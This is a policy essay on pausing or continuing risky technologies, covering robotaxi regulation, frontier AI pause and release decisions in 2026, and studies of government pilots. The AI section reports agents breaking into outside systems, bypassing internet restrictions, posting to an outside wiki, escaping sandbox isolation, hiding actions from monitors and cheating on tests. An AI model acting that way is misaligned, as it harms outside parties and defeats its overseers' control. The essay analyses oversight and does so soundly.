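Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known case against waiting for safer driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer, under hundreds of assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly every case in the short term and in every case in the long term. The difference reached hundreds of thousands of American lives in the short term and more than half a million in the long term.

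Suppose driverless cars that were 10 percent safer than human drivers took over a tenth of American driving. At the 2013 level of road deaths, they would prevent about 327 deaths a year. Waiting ten years for nearly perfect cars would therefore mean about 3,270 more deaths, unless early use delayed the better cars. Kalra and Groves expected early use to bring those cars sooner, because developers would learn from the cars on the road.

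Critics, including Koopman, first object to using the average human driver as the standard. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. Suppose a sober, attentive driver has half the average risk of a fatal crash. A robotaxi with 10 percent less risk than average would still have 80 percent more risk than the sober driver. It would increase deaths if it mostly replaced careful taxi drivers, but reduce them by much more than 10 percent if most of the drivers it replaced were drunk. An oversight body therefore needs to know which drivers the service replaces.

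They also point out that driverless cars fail in new ways and may harm different people. A human driver who has just hit someone might panic, but would probably not pull over with the person still under the car. Human drivers also enter work zones by mistake, but seven seldom enter the same one in a single night. A fleet could reduce total deaths while exposing road workers, firefighters or pedestrians to more danger. The number of lives saved doesn't settle whether those people should accept the extra risk, especially if a modest delay or restriction could remove it.

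The argument for early use is still strong, because a halt also harms people. But it depends on the cars already being safer than human drivers, and in August 2023 the commission had no good evidence that they were. By 2026, there was fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars were safer on city streets, but little that they were safer on freeways. Someone who accepted Kalra and Groves's conclusion could therefore have supported both continued street service and the freeway restriction.

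### What a narrower remedy changed

The April 2026 rules, some of which took effect at once and others later, gave the DMV an explicit general power to restrict a company's operations. Its older rules, in *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, have sections on refusing, suspending and revoking a permit, but none on restricting one. The department could already obtain a partial remedy if a company agreed to it, as happened with the fleet reduction of August 2023, but under the new rules it doesn't need the company's agreement.

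This makes it reasonable for a regulator to act on weaker evidence. Suppose that a freeway fault, if it persists, will do 3 units of harm a month. Barring the cars from freeways would do 1 unit of harm a month to riders and the company, and suspending the whole service would do 10. The regulator should bar the cars from freeways once it is more than 33 percent sure that the fault persists. If its only option were to suspend the whole service, it should let the cars continue even if it were certain of the fault, because the suspension would do more harm than the fault.

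The November order let most of the trial continue. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, according to Freedom Bunker, and those on city streets still provide benefits and evidence. The company also still has income to pay for repairs, whereas Cruise lost its income in California when the DMV suspended its driverless service. The department could have been harsher, since Inside Global Tech notes that an imminent hazard is also a ground for revoking a permit.

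The company has some protection against a hasty restriction. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* gives a company facing an immediate restriction five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime, so the DMV can act on a danger before hearing the company's evidence.

The same rules address the problem that Cruise exposed. The DMV can now demand details of every incident of a given kind, including video, the software version and what the company has done to prevent another. It can set a shorter deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard, and it can start an inquiry based on a credible public report alone, such as a video posted online. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue notices when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass each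 notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent.

The department also stopped requiring companies to report every time a test car left autonomous mode, even as a routine precaution. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports gave little insight into safety. Companies now report failures that stop the system from driving reliably. That should produce a clearer record, but it gives companies more say over which events count. A car may drive into a work zone without registering any failure, which makes reports from police and road crews more important.

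A narrow restriction would have been an inadequate response to Cruise. Keeping its cars off certain roads would have reduced the danger they posed, but the DMV would still have depended on reports it no longer trusted. A regulator that can impose narrow restrictions may also be tempted to keep restricting a company when it should suspend the permit. Another failed repair by Waymo would raise the question of suspension, because it would cast doubt on how the company tests its software for every road, including city streets, which also have construction zones.

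New permissions still require little driving. A company that wants to extend a light-vehicle permit to new areas or conditions must complete at least 25,000 test miles throughout the intended operating area and update its safety case. If its cars made a dangerous work-zone error once every million miles, those tests would have only a 2.5 percent chance of revealing it. The DMV could learn far more from the same effort by requiring tests of the situations it is worried about. Waymo can set up lane closures on a test track, vary the cones, signs and lighting, and check the results against real closures with a specialist at the wheel. Its cars could drive through thousands of closures before they carry passengers on California freeways without a driver again.

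## Release and pause decisions on general-purpose AI models

In the United States, a developer can release a general-purpose AI model without a permit like the one California's DMV requires of robotaxi companies. Developers therefore usually start the process of deciding whether to release, hold or withdraw a model, and they often make the final decision too. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work because of what their models had done or might do. OpenAI did so several times and published its reasons, so its decisions best show how a developer weighs a pause. Most of the evidence about them comes from OpenAI itself.

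### Who can stop a release

Developers' published safety policies are clearer about how the company approves a release than about what would stop one. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve companies at least half marks for their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead. For a commitment to halt when safeguards fall short, no company got more than half marks, and only four got that many:

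- OpenAI promised to halt development of a model with critical capabilities, but did not say whether it would withdraw one already in use.
- Anthropic promised to pause training of more capable models, with weaker wording about release. It has since dropped the promise.
- Meta promised to stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so its promise weakens as other models catch up.
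- xAI said only that it might shut a system down temporarily.

The three companies with board-level oversight give their boards different powers. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Anthropic's board approves the safety policy and receives reports on each model, but the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, sees those decisions before the release.

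At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it. The Safety and Security Committee can review the leaders' decision and demand reports. Under OpenAI's published framework, the board can reverse the decision or order a different course. OpenAI's agreement with California's Attorney General also lets the committee itself halt a release.

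### Releases that developers could and could not take back

OpenAI faced the problem of irreversible release as early as February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and released the full model, about twelve times the size of the first version, in November. OpenAI made each decision itself, and no law or published policy set conditions for the next release. During this period, it shared the model with outside researchers, watched for misuse and built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text. In November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

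OpenAI released a larger model at each stage instead of giving the same model to more users, which limited what it could learn from the stages. A small model's clean record is weak evidence about a larger one that writes more convincingly, and OpenAI could not recall any version once it was public. Waiting longer would also not have kept the full model out of public hands, because others could reproduce it. In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy, which they said had taken about $50,000 of computing. The nine-month delay was still reasonable, since it inconvenienced users little and gave researchers time to work on detection.

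Five years later, the US government considered whether to restrict open weights in general. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave the question to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy. In July 2024, the agency advised against restrictions for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify them or to rule them out for good. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

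Monitoring cannot undo a release, so this advice works only if dangerous abilities appear gradually and the government learns of harm quickly. If one generation of models helps criminals a little, the government can restrict the next generation before it helps them a lot. But if developers publish a new generation every six months and crimes take a year to show up in police records, two more generations will be public by the time the evidence arrives.

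In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed an open model that was already a month late. According to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, he wanted more safety tests because nobody can recall weights after publication. Before publishing the model, gpt-oss, that August, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It found that even this copy stayed below OpenAI's "High" risk level. The test imitated what somebody with the weights might do, which OpenAI could not have learned from hosting the model.

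An update to GPT-4o was much easier to withdraw because OpenAI hosted the model. OpenAI released the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025, and it turned out to flatter them and endorse bad ideas. The company began restoring the old version on 28 April, which took about a day. The quick withdrawal limited the harm but could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice.

OpenAI first tried the update on a small share of users, who liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted well. The trial had measured approval, which flattery increases, so a staged rollout that expanded whenever approval rose would have spread the fault faster. OpenAI later said it would block a release over such problems even when the results from users looked good.

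### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI has promised to slow or stop its work whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. It judges this mainly by its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels of dangerous capability. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. One of the framework's criteria for tracking a danger is that the harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It is less clear how much remaining risk is acceptable. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25 percent for defining the risk they would tolerate.

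The table lists OpenAI's main pauses and delays between July and October 2026. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

| What stopped | When | What prompted it | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use of a model built for long tasks | Disclosed 20 July | Failures that earlier tests had missed | New tests, closer monitoring and more control for users |
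| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, disclosed 18 August | A break-in by OpenAI's agents in July | Stronger isolation of research systems and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The break-in and early findings about GPT-6 Astra | New security requirements and more evidence of good behaviour |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Delayed 7 August, began 3 September | Signs of Critical hacking ability | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |
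| Other training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | An agent that got round its internet restrictions | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further attack tests |

During a hacking test, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it again. The two-week training pause was narrower. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says that some research and training continued and that the pause did not cover any product customers used.

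The two-week pause was sound. Many training runs depended on the same kind of research systems, so continuing unchanged would have exposed outsiders to the same danger again. A training pause is also easy to reverse because the company keeps the model and can resume where it stopped. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security work, and the monitoring alone uses roughly a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored. But a second break-in could have cost other companies far more, and they had no say in whether to take the risk.

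OpenAI kept its largest run paused for longer while it used smaller ones to check its safeguards and the models' behaviour. In Kwon and Lippman's model, this is the middle option between expanding and stopping. Checks on smaller runs may miss abilities that appear only in a larger one. The large run restarted on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

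Neither the August post nor *Path to Astra* specifies what result from the smaller runs would have kept the large run on hold. Neither mentions the board or the Safety and Security Committee, so outsiders can't tell from them whether those bodies ordered the pauses, approved them or heard about them afterwards.

### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities, not because of the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had played no part. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns. OpenAI made the decision itself and, according to a White House official, informed the administration voluntarily.

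On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and began the release two days later, but it limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that this group included the US government and companies that OpenAI declined to name. Other defenders would get access through OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme once the company was confident that the model had "the right calibration".

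Like California's freeway restriction on Waymo, this limited the most dangerous use and let the rest continue. OpenAI also started with safeguards it expected to be too strict, accepting that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and planned to loosen them later. Starting strict makes sense when a mistaken refusal wastes an hour of a user's time and a mistaken permission could help somebody attack a hospital. But an outsider couldn't check whether the safeguards had reached "the right calibration".

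OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards came from its own tests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would still have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The release therefore depended on the other safeguards, such as automatic filters, tighter limits on riskier accounts and monitoring that can stop a task.

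OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Sol tried it in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. *Path to Astra* does not give the number of tests. If there were 100, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3 percent by the rule of three.

The UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from a different simulation. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for Sol. The institute had switched off the filters that block hacking, and it counted completed attacks, so a more capable model would score higher even if it were no more willing to attack. The result still weakens OpenAI's claim that Astra stays within its task more reliably than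 Sol. The result became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began.

Releasing a restricted version was defensible because OpenAI could tighten or withdraw a hosted model, and defenders could use it to find flaws before criminals did. The company's reporting was harder to defend. Two days after the release began, it acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an earlier episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour. Until it follows them, a lack of incident reports from OpenAI is no more reassuring than one from Cruise.

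### The September pause and the restart

On 20 September, a research agent bypassed a block on live internet access and exchanged messages with an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused the other work listed in the table. It also abandoned the model involved, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quotes the company's report.

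Accounts differ on when the incident happened and what caused the pause. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably because of a dropped digit, while OpenAI's report gives 20 September. The company later said that work resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* links the pause to reports of agents exceeding their tasks on US government websites, while OpenAI's report links it to the escape of 20 September.

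The incident did little direct harm, but it was strong evidence against the company's controls. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the internet, and in August the company had described new controls meant to prevent such access. Suppose a board had been 90 percent sure that these controls were adequate. If adequate controls had a 5 percent chance of failing within a month and inadequate ones a 50 percent chance, a single failure in that month would reduce the board's confidence to 47 percent. The board would then have good reason to stop all work that relied on those controls, as OpenAI did.

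The response to the alert was also slow. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. That rule applied to alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries, and an unauthorised route to the internet seems to be such a violation.

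Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape isolation, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October, but it did not publish its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, until 23 October. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

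On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

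Eleven days is a short time to find and repair faults of this kind. A longer pause would have been worthwhile if independent reviewers had used the time to test the repairs. Without those reviewers, OpenAI, which wanted to resume, was the only judge of whether it had met the condition for doing so.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had listed staying within authorised limits among Astra's main improvements. A good result for one version was therefore poor evidence about the next, closely related version. Holding the model back was the right decision because customers would have given it access to their own systems, and they still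 had the earlier version to use.

### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Stelling and colleagues criticise other companies for weakening their policies without clear justification, but treat Anthropic's change as one it explained.

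Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the world less safe, because less careful developers will carry on and set the pace. To see when that is true, suppose a careful developer's new model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, which two more months of work would reduce to 1 percent. A rival's model has a 10 percent chance. The chance of at least one disaster is 14.5 percent if the careful developer goes ahead and 10.9 percent if it pauses.

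So pausing alone still helps, unless it makes the rival more dangerous. Customers might move to the rival during the delay, or the rival might cut its own testing to exploit its lead. In this example, the rival's risk would have to rise from 10 to nearly 14 percent to cancel the benefit of the pause. That could happen, but a developer that uses the argument should estimate the effect rather than assume it.

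The new condition is also least likely to be met when competition is closest. If two developers are level and each will pause only if it has a lead, neither will pause, even though each might gladly do so if the other did.

Anthropic has paused some of its work since then. In mid-August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic posted on 31 August, disclosed that the company had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic had revealed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Stopping the riskiest tests and environments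 was a proportionate response. Anthropic still paused work under its weaker policy, but that policy gives outsiders less reason to expect future pauses.

### The case for learning through use

Developers argue that some faults appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's best evidence comes from a model for long tasks that its own staff used. The model failed in ways that no earlier test had revealed, so the company paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models gradually and learning at each step.

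This trial was well designed because it had few users, OpenAI could end it at once, and its results changed what the company did next. It gives less support to releasing a model to the public to learn about it, since OpenAI found these faults without doing so. The argument also assumes that a small trial exposes few people to harm, but even a test can harm outsiders when models can act on outside systems. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and the Hugging Face break-in happened in an evaluation before any release.

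Critics reply that developers pause only after something has gone wrong. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment and describing it in detail. But he complains that people now expect models to misbehave and respond only when the misbehavior causes a practical problem for a planned release. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* adds that the July break-in had visible precursors, as the models had increasingly probed their surroundings and communicated with one another during training.

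The record of 2026 supports the critics on training but not on release. OpenAI's two training pauses followed a break-in and an escape, but it delayed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before either model had harmed the public. One likely reason is that OpenAI had a rule and a set of tests for release, while its monitoring of training was much weaker. Until the summer, it did not apply its closest monitoring to every training run where a model used tools.

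A developer could pause earlier by acting on near misses. Suppose one in 100 attempts by a model to probe a restricted system leads to a breach. A company that stops to investigate after ten attempts runs about a 10 percent risk of a breach before it acts, while one that waits for a breach will see an average of 100 attempts first. The company would have to decide how many attempts trigger a pause before training begins, because staff eager to finish a run can find a harmless explanation for each new attempt. If the most worried staff have already left, as in Gieczewski and Kosterina's shrinking organisation, those who remain will find such explanations more convincing.

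### Competition and outside checks

Competition gives developers a reason to shorten the checks that might lead to a pause. In April 2025, OpenAI was giving some safety testers only days with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. By August 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them more to lose by falling behind. Competition did not stop OpenAI from delaying Astra by several weeks, but all of the company's pauses of known length were short.

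Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both allowed the companies to judge their safeguards against what competitors were doing. In its earlier policy, Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already released an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, Anthropic's own release would add little risk. That may be true of a single release, but if every developer applies the same reasoning, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

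Meta has opposed a general slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He holds that each company can decide for itself when to wait. That works when the harm falls mostly on the company and its customers, who can take their business elsewhere, but less well for an attack on a third party, because the developer bears little of the harm.

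Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the opposite view three days earlier in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: placing evaluators from outside organisations inside the companies, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The second step comes closer to Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, but no regulator would set the cap.

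Developers are reluctant to pause alone. A company is more likely to pause if it can trust a rival's claim to be doing the same, and evaluators embedded in both companies could help by confirming those claims. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI shows that outsiders with enough access can find faults that a company has missed. To judge whether a paused company should resume, evaluators would also need time to check its repairs and freedom to publish what they find. None of the twelve companies assessed by Stelling and colleagues had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

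On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). If the companies keep to it, board committees will become much more common than Stelling and colleagues found. The audits' value will depend on what the auditors may examine. Anthropic's earlier policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its own procedures. An auditor with that mandate could have confirmed that OpenAI held all the required meetings before it restarted training on 1 October, without testing whether an agent could still reach the internet.

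## Studies of many government pilots, bans and cancellations

The histories of robotaxis and AI developers cover only a few decisions, most of which drew attention because something had gone wrong. Studies of dozens or hundreds of government pilots can show patterns in what officials expand and what they drop. In China, ministries extended policies nationwide after pilots that exaggerated their benefits. In the United States, cities let most of their successful trials lapse. The main counts for AI cover only cancelled systems, so they are less useful for estimating how often oversight bodies make either mistake.

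### Why Chinese pilots looked too good

China's central government usually tries a major reform in a few places before deciding whether to adopt it nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to trace 633 of these experiments between 1980 and 2020, on subjects from carbon trading to farm insurance. The experiments lasted 2.25 years on average and usually added new sites in stages. About 54 percent became national policy, and most of the rest stopped spreading without any announcement.

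A pilot predicts national results well only if its sites resemble the rest of the country. The government's planning commission calls a balanced choice of sites the most important criterion. Yet in 81 percent of the experiments, the pilot sites were richer on average than the places left out. The difference was statistically significant at the 10 percent level in half of the experiments, compared with the tenth or so that would be expected by chance alone.

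Wang and Yang estimate that officials' conflicts of interest account for nearly half of the bias towards richer places. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22 percent more likely to be promoted, while a failed experiment brought no such gain. Leaders with good prospects of promotion joined more experiments. Ministers also favoured provinces where they had once worked, which received 29 percent more experiments from the minister's department.

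They also tested more innocent explanations. The bias was slightly larger for simple experiments than for complex ones, which counts against the idea that ministries chose rich places because they can manage a complicated trial. It was also larger when the ministry had set no timetable for national adoption, which is when it had most to learn. That counts against the idea that ministries cared little about balance because they had already decided to adopt the policy.

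Once an experiment began, local governments spent about 5 percent more on the policy area being tested. Leaders with the most to gain from promotion increased spending the most. When a policy went national, places that had not taken part in the pilot did not increase their spending in this way. The pilots had therefore measured the combined effect of the policy and of extra money and attention that the rest of the country would not receive.

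A careful government could have allowed for all this, but China's apparently gave policies credit for the effects of good luck and ambitious officials. Wang and Yang tested this by looking at events that affected a pilot site but had nothing to do with the policy's merits. One was a windfall from land sales, which they predicted from national interest rates and the slope of the local terrain. If a site's land revenue doubled, the policy on trial there became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. A change of local leader that raised the incentive to win promotion by one standard deviation made it 7.1 points more likely.

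### What happened when the policies went national

The effect on economic growth was 74 percent smaller in the rest of the country than at the pilot sites. If a policy's benefits shrink that much and its costs stay the same, the pilot's benefits must be about 3.8 times its costs for the policy to break even nationally. A ministry that extended every policy with a profitable pilot would adopt many that lost money elsewhere.

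Some of the 74 percent may be due to luck. The comparison covers only policies that went national, and ministries presumably chose them partly for their good pilot results. Drug trials that stop early for benefit tend to have lucky results for a similar reason. Either way, a ministry should discount the pilot's results.

Rich sites and extra effort both tend to raise the measured benefit, so the usual mistake is to expand too much. But a policy that mainly helps poor counties may look useless in rich ones, and the government may drop it without trying it where it would have worked.

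One reform shows how a broader trial can prevent the first mistake. From 2003, China let some counties deal directly with their province on financial matters, bypassing the level of government in between. The first counties were much richer than average, but later rounds brought in poorer ones. The reform helped the richer counties grow and slowed growth in the poorer ones. Wang and Yang calculate that its net effect nationwide would have been about zero. The experiment ended in 2015 and the reform never went national. If the government had decided after the first two years, it would have seen results mainly from the counties that gained.

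A ministry testing an AI tutor could make the same error by starting in well-funded schools with the supplier's engineers on hand. It could instead choose schools at random and give each one only the money and staff that every school would get later. The results would probably be less impressive but more useful for deciding whether to expand the program.

These findings don't show that China would have done better without pilots. Almost half of the policies stopped before reaching the whole country, and some of those might have done serious damage if adopted nationwide. The database also leaves out local ideas that never won central support, so it provides little evidence about good trials that nobody started. Wang and Yang suggest that competition for promotion could make Chinese officials experiment too much, whereas in federal systems each state is tempted to let others experiment first.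 The journal version, Wang and Yang (2025), keeps the main findings about richer sites, extra effort and the government's failure to fully account for them.

A policy's spread also depends on who promotes it. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) examined 3.7 million Chinese policy documents from 2004 to 2020. When the local leader who had created a policy left office, the rate at which other places adopted it fell by about 40 percent. The policies had not become any worse, so some useful ones probably stalled because they had lost their sponsor.

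A national order that nobody has tried locally can mislead a government, just as a biased pilot can. Excessive expansion remained a problem even as the number of new experiments fell, from a peak of 76 in 2013 to just over half that by 2020. Over the same period, local governments became more likely to copy central orders word for word, and some provinces built wind farms where there was little wind. Luo and colleagues estimate that policies badly matched to local conditions cost ¥400 billion a year in lost output.

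### Successful trials that American cities dropped

American cities had much better evidence than Chinese ministries and made little use of it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 73 randomised trials in 30 cities. The cities ran them with a "nudge unit", a team that uses behavioural research to improve public services. Each trial tested a change to a letter, email or similar message, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine.

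These changes should have been easy to adopt. They cost little, city staff had helped to design them, and the cities had dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began. On average, the new messages raised the share of people who paid, registered or otherwise responded from about 15 percent to about 17 percent.

DellaVigna and colleagues then spent a year asking the departments what they had done next. Only 20 of the 73 trials led the city to adopt a tested change. The table shows how adoption varied. The counts in its first three rows are calculated from the percentages in the article.

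| Type of trial | Trials | Changes adopted |
|---|---|---|
| The change appeared to make things worse | 16 | 4 (25%) |
| It appeared to help, but the result could be chance | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| It clearly helped | 33 | 10 (30%) |
| The city already sent a similar message | 21 | 14 (67%) |
| The city created the message for the trial | 52 | 6 (12%) |

The cities therefore dropped 23 changes that had clearly helped and kept four that seemed to have done harm. The average improvement was 0.9 percentage points, and it would have been 2.7 if they had adopted every effective change.

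Evidence may have mattered more than the first three rows suggest. Cities adopted 38 percent of the changes with the largest effects and 17 percent of those with the smallest. Each group had only about 24 trials, so chance could have produced this difference or hidden a larger one. Even so, the difference is smaller than one would expect from the earlier experiments in which officials responded strongly to good news.

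Whether the message already existed was a far better predictor. Researchers and nudge-unit staff forecast that this would make a difference of 11 percentage points, but it made a difference of 55. Printing costs cannot explain the gap, because the pattern was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Differences in how well cities are run cannot explain it either, because the gap also appeared between trials within the same city.

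DellaVigna and colleagues blame organisational inertia. When a city already sends a letter, somebody has the job of sending it, and changing the wording takes little work. A message created for a trial has no such routine. The cities that failed to adopt new messages had stopped sending anything, rather than choosing a different wording. City employees said more priority from their leaders would help most, and they rated reminders and stronger evidence least helpful.

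The cities did not choose at random which messages would be new, so officials may have cared less about the new ones. The gap remained just as large after DellaVigna and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the trials, but they could not observe what officials believed beforehand.

Dropping a cheap change that clearly worked is under-experimentation, even if no official decided to drop it. With AI, inertia could lead a city to lose a useful system or keep a bad one. A separate AI advice service might disappear when its grant runs out, even if it has done well, while a poorly performing AI feature that a supplier adds to software the city already uses might stay for years. To avoid both mistakes, a council could name an official who must decide by a fixed date whether to keep the system and explain the decision in public.

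The share of trials that governments expand is not enough to show whether they expand too many or too few. Kremer and colleagues found that 24 percent of 41 development projects with American aid funding reached more than a million people, according to DellaVigna and colleagues' article, which compares this with China's figure of 54 percent. The American rate could still be too high if only a tenth of the projects deserved to grow that large, and the Chinese rate could be too low if three-quarters of the policies were good.

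### Counting cancelled algorithms

Research on automated government systems has mostly started from cancelled projects. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) investigated why public bodies abandon computer systems that assist or replace officials in making decisions. They found 61 cancelled projects in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe, according to Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022).

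The researchers wrote in The MJ, a British magazine for local government, that they searched for cases, studied documents and interviewed people in several sectors. The systems they found included tools for detecting benefit fraud, scoring risks to families, predicting crime and assessing performance. They counted paused systems along with cancelled ones, so the total may include some that later returned.

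In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) analysed 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm. They describe a typical campaign as moving through six phases, often more than once: people discover a harm, diagnose its cause, publicise it, argue with the organisation, get a decision and see the system shut down. Both the technology and the organisation around it can make abandonment easier or harder.

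The study defines abandonment as a decision to stop because of actual or potential harm. That leaves out systems that organisations dropped for costing too much or not working. This definition is useful for studying how campaigns succeed, but it cannot show how often harm is the reason for a cancellation.

Well-known cases differ in who forced the decision and how long the system had run. In August 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Students and parents protested, and the government abandoned the results after four days. That same month, the Home Office gave up a tool it had used since 2015 to sort visa applications by risk, after campaigners challenged the tool in court. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which wrongly calculated that welfare recipients owed the government money, ran for about four years before the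 government conceded in court that the method was unlawful.

Officials probably dropped the exam algorithm so quickly because its harm was easy to see. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions, while visa applicants were scattered around the world and did not know how the tool had rated them. If these cases are typical, a harmful system lasts longest when the people it harms cannot see what it has done or compare their results.

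### The cancellations nobody hears about

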